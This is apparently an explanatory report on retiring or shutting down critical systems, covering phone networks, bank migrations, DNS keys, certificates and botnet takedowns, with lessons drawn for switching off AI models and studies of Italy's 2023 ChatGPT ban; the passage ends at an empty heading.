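BT, Britain's main landline company, announced in 2017 that it would shut down the analogue phone network and carry calls over broadband. The old network was failing more often, manufacturers had stopped making some of its parts, and the engineers who understood it were retiring. BT planned to finish by the end of 2025.

The most dangerous dependency was telecare, mostly personal alarms that older and disabled people press to call for help. About 2 million people in the UK use it, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025). An analogue alarm signals its monitoring centre by sending sounds down the phone line, and a digital line can corrupt them. The old network also carried enough electricity to run a basic phone during a power cut, while a broadband router needs mains power or a battery.

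Ofcom, the regulator, requires phone companies to provide at least an hour of backup power for customers who depend on a landline to call the emergency services. The rule does not cover alarms, because they call a monitoring centre instead of 999.

Some telecare alarms failed after the switch to digital landlines, and a small number of people died in the resulting incidents. The Department of Health and Social Care attributes these incidents to companies not correctly identifying telecare users, or to technical problems with how the alarm was connected. In December 2023 the industry stopped switching customers without their agreement. In 2024 BT postponed the final date by 13 months, to the end of January 2027, according to the BBC's *BT scraps digital landline switch deadline*.

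Virgin Media made the risk worse between August 2022 and December 2023 by failing to record properly which customers had telecare alarms and by disconnecting telecare customers who did not respond to its messages about the switch. While disconnected, their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. Ofcom (2025) found that these failures had put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk and fined the company £23.8 million. Virgin Media has since contacted 42,991 telecare customers and now keeps trying to reach those who do not reply.

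Phone companies had no complete list of alarm users to start from, since people get alarms from councils, housing associations and shops. They have tried several ways of finding them:

- They match their customer lists against those of councils and alarm providers, under data-sharing agreements.
- They check which lines have dialled the number of an alarm monitoring centre, a step included in the industry's checklist, *Telecoms Modernisation* (2026).
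- They ask customers directly, by letter, text, phone or a knock on the door. A national campaign in June 2025 also urged users and their families to come forward, according to *Telecare users and their loved ones across the UK urged to speak*.

Call records can be used to find alarms without anyone having to answer a letter. But they can miss an alarm that has not made a call for a long time, and its owner may not know if it has stopped working. The provider Progress Lifeline makes automated calls asking people who have not pressed their alarm recently to test it. In a recent round, 60% responded, and 23% of those reported a problem with their equipment.

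Councils were more confident than their records justified. In a spring 2025 survey reported in Partners in Care and Health's *Digital switchover*, 63 of 64 councils were very or fairly confident that they could manage the switch with little disruption to telecare. But 19 of the 42 councils that answered a question about matching their telecare users to phone companies did not know how many they had matched. Only about two-fifths of the councils responsible for adult social care took part in the survey, and those further behind may have been less likely to reply.

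Councils also cannot match people they don't know about. The consumer group Which? points out that online shops still sell analogue alarms that ring a relative instead of a monitoring centre. People who buy these alarms are not on any council's list, and checking for calls to monitoring centres would not find them either.

By the summer of 2026, the people left were mostly the hardest to move. Many needed an engineer but had not replied to offers of a visit. In a trial described in techUK's *Event Roundup* (2026), phone companies gave Richmond and Wandsworth councils in London a list of vulnerable customers who had not responded. The councils expected 90 names and got about 200. Around 10% had died, and the councils already knew another 25% as telecare users. When staff visited addresses and asked the neighbours, they found someone at home in eight out of ten cases. This approach works, but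 it would be slow and expensive nationwide.

*Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) reported that fewer than 1.5 million UK analogue phone lines remained in September 2026. Households that miss the January 2027 deadline will get a temporary emergency service. Businesses will not, although some still have card terminals, alarms or emergency lift phones on lines they may have forgotten about. *Openreach* (Moore, 2026) reported that the January date still stood in early November. The postponement gave companies time to find many more users, but its success will depend on how many alarms fail after the network closes.

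### TSB's move to a new banking platform

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from systems owned by its former parent, Lloyds, to a new platform built and run by Sabis, the IT company of TSB's new Spanish owner. TSB moved most of its customers over one weekend. The account data was transferred correctly, but the platform did not work properly, and up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it received 225,492 complaints in the first year.

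TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to find out why its 2018 IT migration went wrong. According to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds*, the review concluded that the bank had gone live with a system that was "neither stable nor complete" and that Sabis was not ready to run it. The review also criticised the board for not asking some common-sense questions.

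The main failure was in testing. TSB had no separate copy of the platform for testing its performance, Tech Monitor reports. Engineers had to use the real one, which already supported some live services, and protecting those services limited what they could try. The platform ran in two data centres, but Sabis recommended testing only one, to avoid interrupting TSB's cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. Testing only one increased the risk of a much longer interruption. TSB later accepted that testing both might have revealed the faults in advance, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

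TSB's IT failure cost the bank £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). The fraud losses arose because criminals targeted TSB customers during the disruption.

Computer Weekly reports that IBM, which TSB called in to help, said it had handled a similar move at another financial organisation by running several trial moves, reversing each one and fixing the problems before launch. It then opened the new platform to the project team first, then to staff, selected customers and finally everyone else. IBM was describing its own success and sells this kind of work, but its method would have exposed far fewer customers to an unready platform.

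Even routine changes carry some risk. TSB later told Parliament that planned changes to its systems were the most common cause of its incidents. It also cited a finding by Britain's financial regulator that changes caused 20% of IT outages at financial firms in 2017–18, slightly more than cyber attacks did.

### Why Horizon is still running

The Post Office has known for years that it needs to replace Horizon, the accounting system in its branches, but it has no replacement ready. Fujitsu supplies Horizon under a contract signed in July 1999. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing from branches, and the Post Office and other authorities wrongly prosecuted more than 900 of the sub-postmasters who ran them.

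For much of that time the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. Its prosecutions relied on Horizon's figures, so admitting serious faults would have cast doubt on the convictions. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the original version had not been remotely robust, but that the version then in use was much better. The second finding made it easier to justify keeping Horizon. By then, switching it off would have closed counters across the country, because branches needed it to serve customers.

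The Post Office tried to build its own replacement, New Branch IT, and meant to move branches to it before Fujitsu's contract ended on 31 March 2025. The project fell so far behind that the Post Office had to extend the contract. It later abandoned the project and planned to spend £492 million on outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

Fujitsu's Horizon contract has been extended again, until 31 March 2027, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. The Post Office has said it may need another 6 to 12 months after that. It says the consultancy Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu while other companies prepare the new system. This allows the Post Office to change suppliers before it can replace the software.

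The Post Office has signed contracts with OneView Commerce and Escher as part of replacing Horizon. Its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* says that branches will get the new till system in phases, but that the timetable is still being worked out. Horizon could therefore reach its thirtieth year in use. Branches still had no other way to trade, even after the scandal made clear the harm a faulty system can do.

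### Changing the internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, uses digital signatures to protect against forged answers. These signatures all trace back to a single root key. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, need the current root key to check them. When a new root key replaces the old one for signing, any resolver that checks signatures but lacks the new key treats genuine answers as forgeries. To its users, most of the internet would seem to be down.

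ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, planned to change the system's root key for the first time on 11 October 2017. It published the new key that July so that resolvers could begin trusting it. Some resolver software had recently begun to report which keys it had, and by September several per cent of the resolvers sending reports had only the old one. ICANN postponed the change about two weeks before the deadline.

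Those reports were hard to interpret because they counted resolvers rather than the people who relied on them. A resolver might serve millions of customers or a single test machine, and many had temporary addresses that ICANN could not trace to an owner. ICANN spent another year on publicity and further measurement, then changed the key on 11 October 2018, even though some resolvers still reported only the old one. Few users lost service. The change planned for 2017 might have gone just as well, but ICANN had no way to know that. Waiting did little harm because the old key had not been compromised.

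ICANN allowed much more time for the next change. It published the new key on 11 January 2025 and scheduled the changeover for 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. Verisign, which helps to run the root of the DNS, explains in *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Initial Observations* that the long wait also gives operators time to update their software or install the key by hand.

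ICANN reported that in July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers sending reports had the new key, close to the pattern before the 2018 change. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, described the work as largely invisible to the public. That was possible because the old and new keys could coexist for months, and most resolvers could switch without anyone having to ask their users.

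### Cancelling web certificates within days

Certificates are a harder case because their owners may have only hours to replace them. A certificate is a digital file that helps a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine website. Companies called certificate authorities issue them under rules set by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers. An authority must cancel a faulty certificate it has issued within 24 hours for the most serious faults, or within five days for many others. If a site has not installed a replacement by then, some visitors may see a security warning or be unable to reach it.

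These deadlines did not exist when hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. They issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google that someone used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in and cancelled the fraudulent certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. After the attack came to light at the end of August, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether.

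This also affected DigiNotar's genuine certificates, including many that Dutch public services relied on. The Dutch government first asked browser makers to exempt its own certificates, then withdrew its trust in DigiNotar a few days later. Even during an active attack, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands because the government depended on the certificates and organisations needed time to replace them. Later that year, the CA/Browser Forum adopted its first common rules, with a 24-hour deadline.

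In 2020 the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt deliberately missed a five-day deadline for cancelling certificates affected by a bug. Website owners can publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their site, and the bug had stopped Let's Encrypt from always checking that list properly. It affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of those in use. Let's Encrypt cancelled about 1.7 million by the deadline, nearly all of which the owners had already replaced. It left most of the others alone to avoid breaking the sites that used them. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the rest would soon expire anyway.

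DigiCert, one of the largest commercial certificate authorities, faced a 24-hour deadline in July 2024. Customers can prove that they control a website by adding a random code to its DNS records. In some cases the code has to start with an underscore, which keeps it separate from names that an outsider might be able to register. DigiCert had sometimes left the underscore out, which made the check less secure but did not mean that any particular certificate was fraudulent.

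The mistake affected 83,267 web certificates, according to Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report. They belonged to about 6,800 customers, as SecurityWeek (2024) reported. The deadline held for less than a day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will cancel their certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 18:50 | A court in Utah forbids it to cancel those of one customer, Alegeus |
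| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow delays of up to five days |
| 1 August | DigiCert stops judging requests and gives everyone who needs it until 3 August |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has cancelled all 83,267 |

Alegeus runs websites where employees of American companies manage their benefits, according to heise's *DigiCert*. It asked for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until a court can consider the matter properly. The applicant must show, among other things, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm and that the order would be in the public interest, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). The judge granted the order about an hour after Alegeus applied, before DigiCert could respond. DigiCert then helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and the court lifted the order on 3 August at the two companies'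 joint request.

The order covered only Alegeus, so it does not explain the delay for everyone else. DigiCert had been talking to browser makers since early that morning about customers who ran critical infrastructure. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions, but it left the decision to DigiCert and later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties. DigiCert's notice to customers (2024) offered a delay only in exceptional circumstances. But so many customers asked for one that staff could not check the requests in time, and the company never established how many were justified.

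Most customers struggled because they replaced certificates by hand. Many did not see the warning within 24 hours, and some mistook the email for a scam. Even customers with automatic systems could not always meet the deadline. Heise found that one large German telecoms company ordered extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates. *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, warned of possible temporary disruption to websites and other services.

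Some websites depended on affected certificates that other companies had bought. Calvano (2024), in *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations*, counted 467,827 sites that used material from Yahoo addresses with affected certificates, and 299,959 that used Font Awesome, which supplies icons. Losing an icon or an advertisement would not normally take a site down, and many of the most popular suppliers replaced their certificates on 30 July. But most owners of the sites that used these suppliers would have received no warning, because they were not DigiCert's customers.

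DigiCert was also under pressure to be strict. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out that a month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, after repeated failures that included cancelling certificates late. On the page where Rowley had posted the report, one critic argued that DigiCert should have cancelled everything before telling anyone. Another warned that browser makers might make the deadline so short that no customer could reach a court in time. Either step would make the rule easier to enforce, but it would hurt customers, who also need notice to replace their certificates.

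### What careful owners do before the switch-off

The safest retirements start with an inventory based on evidence of actual use. Owners can forget a system they rely on, as firms did with the old phone lines in their lifts, and questionnaires miss people who don't reply. The provider of a hosted AI model starts with better information than the phone companies had, because its records show which accounts call the model, though not who depends on those accounts. An organisation that has to remove a model from its own systems, as the Pentagon set out to do with Anthropic's Claude, also needs to find out where the model is being used.

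Owners can find more hidden dependencies by switching the system off briefly and turning it back on. In 2020, before GitHub stopped accepting passwords from programs that used its service, it refused them for a few hours on announced dates so that anyone who had missed the warnings would notice in time to fix the problem. This is safe only if someone will notice and a short failure does no serious harm. Virgin Media's disconnections did not meet those conditions, since an alarm user might discover the problem only after a fall. *Telecoms Modernisation* commits phone companies to start with a small group of customers who rarely use their landline and have no known vulnerability.

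A fixed date gives users a reason to act, but owners need to be able to change it. ICANN and BT both postponed because they had evidence that going ahead could cut people off. The Post Office has kept extending its contract because the replacement was late, and the extensions reduce the pressure to finish it. DigiCert's second deadline worked better than its first because it allowed time for the work and was not extended for anyone.

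The last users need a fallback that costs enough or ends soon enough that they don't stay on it. Britain's emergency phone service will cost providers £35 a month before tax for a basic line, more than a modern digital line. Jackson reports that Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the lines, calls the service temporary and expects providers to keep moving customers off it. BT also planned a simpler replacement for customers without broadband, which would let them keep their existing phones and alarms until the end of 2030, but neither service helps when nobody knows that a customer has an alarm.

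An owner who needs to stop a dangerous AI model may have only hours, which is too little time to send letters or visit users at home. The DigiCert case suggests that users would then depend on preparations they had already made. For an AI service, that would mean having software that can switch automatically to another model, and staff who have tested their work on that model.

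## What botnet takedowns achieve, measured by infections and attacks

The criminals who run a botnet want to keep it going, and most owners of the infected computers do not know their machines are infected. Researchers can judge a takedown by counting infected machines or attacks before and after it. Operators have often lost control of a botnet within a day, but machines can stay infected for years, and criminals have rebuilt many services within weeks.

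### What a takedown removes

A botnet is a network of computers and other devices, such as routers and web cameras, infected with malicious software. The software contacts its operator for instructions, which might be to steal passwords, send spam or join a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In the simplest design, every machine contacts a central command server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass instructions to one another, so police have no single server to seize.

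A takedown can target any of four things:

- **The command servers.** Police seize them or ask the hosting company to disconnect them.
- **The internet addresses that lead to the servers.** Defenders often redirect these to a computer of their own, called a sinkhole, which records the machines that make contact but gives them no orders.
- **The operators.** Police arrest them, if they can identify them and the country they live in cooperates.
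- **The software on infected machines.** Owners can delete it themselves or get help from security updates and internet providers. Occasionally police send a command that deletes it.

Seizing servers and addresses is the quickest option, but it leaves every machine infected. The operator may find a way to reconnect to them, and other criminals can break in through the same weakness.

### Conficker six years later

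Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed, but about a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. A group of companies and researchers took over the addresses that infected machines contacted each day. They kept the operators out except for two slips in March 2009, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

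Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to track infections in 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Some internet providers give customers a new address every day, so a weekly count of addresses would include many machines several times. The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses per hour, divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

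Conficker kept spreading without its operators. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the response began. They then fell by a fairly constant percentage each week:

infections after *t* weeks = peak infections × e^(−0.009*t*)

The figure of 0.009 is the median across countries and means that infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infections halves in about 18 months and falls by nine-tenths in almost five years. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected.

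Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to clean up infected computers. These typically told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered help with removing the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries than in others. If the programmes had no effect, a difference as large as the one they measured would still arise by chance about half the time.

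The study compared so few programmes that it could have missed a modest benefit. Germany's centre also opened only in 2010, after the country had done much of its work on Conficker. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the data, but internet providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer had an operator. That would probably have been a mistake, because about 15% of the machines in GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also seemed to have Conficker. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the messages and others were soon reinfected.

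Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation in how badly Conficker hit each country, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates, which would have protected them. Finland has had a system for notifying owners of infected computers since 2005 and has had consistently low infection rates, which the researchers who compared the countries see as a reason for optimism. But Finland is also wealthy, which may partly explain its low rates.

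### Botnets without a central server

Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, still exists despite an attempt to delete it. In late 2023 someone sent the infected devices an update that replaced the malicious software with a harmless program. Nobody has established whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities did this.

In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen monitored what was left of the botnet in 2025. They found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, not far below the roughly 17,000 an earlier study found in 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than about 10 hours, but infected devices spread the software fast enough to replace those that dropped out.

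Nobody seemed to be running Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of the software in circulation and saw no new ones during the study. Infections still jumped in Pakistan in September 2025, from 4 devices to 1,014 at one internet provider, perhaps because people there had started using old devices with known flaws. The researchers warn that the original operators could revive the botnet, because infected devices still follow their old instructions.

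Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet dating from 2003, gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike, working with police in four countries, cut the operator off by feeding the machines false information about one another until they lost contact with the rest of the network.

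*Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reported that the disruption isolated more than 15,000 computers. The botnet's software was still on them, so the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, began working with internet providers to find and warn the owners. Police announced no arrests, and the operator may try to rebuild the botnet.

### Attack-for-hire services

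A booter is a website that sells DDoS attacks, often for less than $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Researchers can count the attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for ones they can misuse. Many booters also advertise a running total of their attacks, which gives researchers a second measure.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) compared the weekly number of attacks between 2016 and 2019 with the number expected from the long-term trend and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for two later rounds of seizures. The first three rows of this table come from the earlier study and the last two from the later one.

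| Action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: the online forum HackForums closes its section for booters | −30% | 13 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize one large booter, Webstresser | −21% | 3 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 website addresses and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: the FBI seizes 48 booters | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks |
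| May 2023: police seize 11 booters | No clear change | – |

The longest effect came when the owner of a marketplace closed it after a call from an FBI agent. Police had arrested the alleged operators of a major booter the month before, so the closure may not explain the whole fall.

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. Differences between countries make it more convincing that the events caused the drops. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell in much of Europe but more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), by Kopp and colleagues, found a smaller fall after the December 2018 seizures, but the study covered only a few months and could not allow for seasonal changes.

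The operation in December 2022 was much larger than the one in 2018, but its effect did not last longer. It took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 seized, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 seized the following May came back, typically within two days. Nine of them had already survived the first round, and Vu and colleagues suggest that the first round had driven out the less committed operators. They regard the estimated fall in attacks as an upper limit, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway.

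The booters that returned had 80–90% fewer visits than before. Attacks still recovered, probably because new booters opened or people changed their methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both rounds of seizures. The seizures therefore hurt the targeted booters far more than the trade as a whole.

Discouraging customers may be more cost-effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising, but growth resumed soon after the campaign ended. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the later study, says the aim should be to ensure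 that "the market never feels stable again".

### From Emotet to StealC

Emotet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to those computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and redirected infected machines to servers they controlled. That April, they used this connection to delete Emotet from the machines.

The Emotet takedown was unusually complete because it removed both the servers and the software, but the botnet was back by November 2021. Criminals rebuilt it by installing a new version on computers already infected by another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, compared with the 1.6 million that American prosecutors had linked to the earlier version.

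Lumma Stealer returned faster. It is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other private data from infected computers, and its developers rented it to other criminals. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 internet addresses that Lumma used. By July, the security company Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity return to near its usual level. Activity fell again that autumn after someone published the personal details of people said to run Lumma, and some customers moved to rivals such as StealC. ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes a newer program, RemusStealer, as a possible variant of Lumma.

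In June 2026, police and companies seized around 50 internet addresses and nearly 200 servers belonging to StealC itself and to Amadey, a botnet that criminals also rented, according to Poireault's *Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026). *世界規模のサイバー犯罪解体作戦、その舞台裏 ESETがAmadeyとStealcの無力化を支援* (ASCII.jp, 2026) explains that investigators had to track many separate groups because customers ran their own servers.

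Four months later, StealC had returned as Stadia RAT, according to Ahmed (2026) in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown*. In November police dismantled more than 100 servers from the rebuilt network but made no arrests, according to Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. A senior German police officer said that criminals who rebuild leave new leads, so a second takedown may be easier.

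According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany also seized servers and addresses in March 2026 behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets that had infected more than three million household devices. Randolph Barr, a security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* (2026), expected criminals to rebuild because the devices were still infected and botnets were still profitable. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new botnet was already emerging, though FastNetMon sells protection against such attacks. In May, Canadian police arrested a man they suspect of running Kimwolf.

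### What made some takedowns last

The peer-to-peer botnet Kelihos survived several technical takeovers until police arrested its operator. It appeared in December 2010, three months after researchers disabled its predecessor, Waledac. According to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, criminals rebuilt it in a sturdier form after each takeover. It ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, and the FBI and CrowdStrike took control of the network.

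An arrest can stop someone from rebuilding a botnet, but it does not clean the infected machines. Mozi and Conficker both kept spreading without anyone in charge. Conficker's operators did not regain control because defenders spent years trying to block every address the machines might use. Blocking only most of the addresses would have achieved little, since the operators needed just one that worked.

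Cooperation between companies also seems to help. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, had learned from earlier takedowns that it could not keep a botnet down for long by itself. It spent a long time building trust with other network operators around the world before it acted against the ngioweb botnet in November 2024, according to BSides Las Vegas' *The Botnet Strikes Back* (2025).

A partial takedown can be worthwhile if it prevents attacks for a few weeks or drives customers away for good. But Emotet's return suggests that even removing all the servers and most of the software may not end a botnet while people who know how to rebuild it remain free. These cases are too few and too different to show how much an arrest adds to a technical takeover.

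### Copied models and hosted models

Botnets are a useful comparison for open-weight AI models because copies of both can end up on machines that nobody has listed. Removing every copy of a banned model would probably be slow. Millions of separate owners took years to get rid of the Conficker worm, even though hardly anyone wanted it.

In some ways, a copied model would be harder to remove than a botnet. Researchers could count Conficker infections because the infected machines kept contacting addresses that defenders controlled, and police could delete Emotet because the machines it infected accepted remote commands. A model can run without contacting another computer, and its publisher usually has no way to send it a command. A person who downloaded a model also knows it is there and may want to keep it. If that person disconnects the computer from the internet, outsiders may have no way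 to tell that the model is still in use.

Other differences would make a banned AI model easier to remove than a botnet. A model file does not copy itself, so it spreads only when people share it, unless someone combines it with self-spreading software like Mozi. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which limits how many people can run them and could help investigators find those who do. Conficker's decline of 37% a year therefore does not predict how quickly copies of a banned model would disappear. Some proposals would limit the spread of dangerous systems before release, partly because copies are hard to recall.

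A hosted model with a cooperative owner has much less in common with a botnet. The provider knows which machines run the model and can stop them without a raid. Unlike many booter operators, it would not normally reopen the service the next day under a similar name. The booter studies would be more relevant if someone defied a ban by renting out access to a copied model. Police could quickly seize the website selling access, but it might return within days, probably with fewer customers.

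Those studies also suggest that customers may move to a surviving service after a lawful shutdown. When the FBI closed two of the three largest booters in 2018, the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. If a government stopped one AI model because people were misusing it, those people could likewise switch to another. Some software might also keep calling the old model, just as one booter customer's program was still sending attack orders to seized sites months after the takedown.

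The biggest difference between taking down a botnet and switching off an AI model is whether users lose something useful. The owner of an infected computer loses nothing useful when the malicious software is removed, yet many owners ignored warnings or never received them. A hospital that relies on an AI model would lose a working tool and have good reason to ask for a delay.

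## Natural experiments with AI services that were cut off

Some of the best evidence of what people lose when an AI service stops comes from natural experiments, in which an event cuts off some users but not others. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was one such event, and ChatGPT outages have been others.

Comparing people's work before and after a cut-off is not enough, because other things change too. Suppose Italian programmers finish 100 tasks in the week before a ban and 90 in the week after, but Easter is approaching and people are going on holiday. If French programmers, who still have the service, go from 100 tasks to 95 over the same weeks, then only five of the ten lost tasks are likely to be due to the ban:

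effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (France after − France before)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ban, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the weeks before the ban. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened and should show no effect.

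The result is an average that includes people who never used the service. If a quarter of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and average output fell by 5%, users' output could have fallen by 20%.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) recount in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that a security flaw had exposed some users' chat histories and personal details earlier that month. OpenAI faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales, and it blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses.

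The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, said publicly that he hoped ChatGPT would return soon because many young people and companies used it for work. OpenAI restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

The ban was useful to researchers because it came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the economy. But users could get round it with a VPN, and they still had some other AI tools. GitHub's Copilot kept working, though it then only completed code as programmers typed. Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists who studied the ban, also list the chatbots Claude and Bard as alternatives, though Google did not launch Bard in the European Union until July. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing the leading chatbot when there were few close substitutes, but not of losing all AI.

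### Effects on programmers

In the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. They concluded that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

The 50% fall applies only to releases, which are versions of a program that other people can install, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The study included about 960 such users in Italy, so roughly 12 fewer people published a release each day. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

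Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It covers over 36,000 users and four working days on each side of the ban, and adds Spain to the comparison. The main measure is whether a user did anything productive on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting code. By this measure, the ban had no clear effect on Italian users as a whole.

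The results differed with experience. Users who joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to do something productive in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Users with older accounts closed fewer issues, the entries that programmers use to track bugs and other jobs. On an average day about 2% of them closed one, and the ban lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points. This second result is weaker because the paper tests many outcomes, and after allowing for that, there is about an 11% chance of seeing such a difference if the ban had no effect.

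The results changed from a 50% loss to a gain for some users more because the papers counted different things than because the evidence changed. Neither paper found a clear overall fall in everyday coding activity. A release may come after weeks of work, so a programmer could postpone it for a few days without writing less code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because its mistakes had been wasting their time. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Or beginners may have worked more without it, since their estimated time on GitHub rose by about eight minutes a day. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt this, because people were active at the same hours of the day as before.

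*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), which covers the whole four-week ban, found the opposite for beginners. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code submitted and changes proposed, by 6.4%, and less experienced programmers had the largest drop. Use of new programming languages, which the study treats as a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, reviews, discussions and issue reports rose by 9.6%.

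The longer study is probably a better guide to a halt lasting weeks, because software projects often take more than four days and people may spend the first few days looking for a way around the ban. But over a longer period, something else in Italy is more likely to change, and with only one country under a ban, researchers cannot easily separate the effects of other changes from those of the ban. Both studies rely on public projects, so they miss the private code that many companies write.

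Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. Searches then fell back over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% over the week among people connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Still, some of the Italians in these studies probably never lost ChatGPT, so a complete cut-off would have had a larger effect.

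### Share prices and financial analysts

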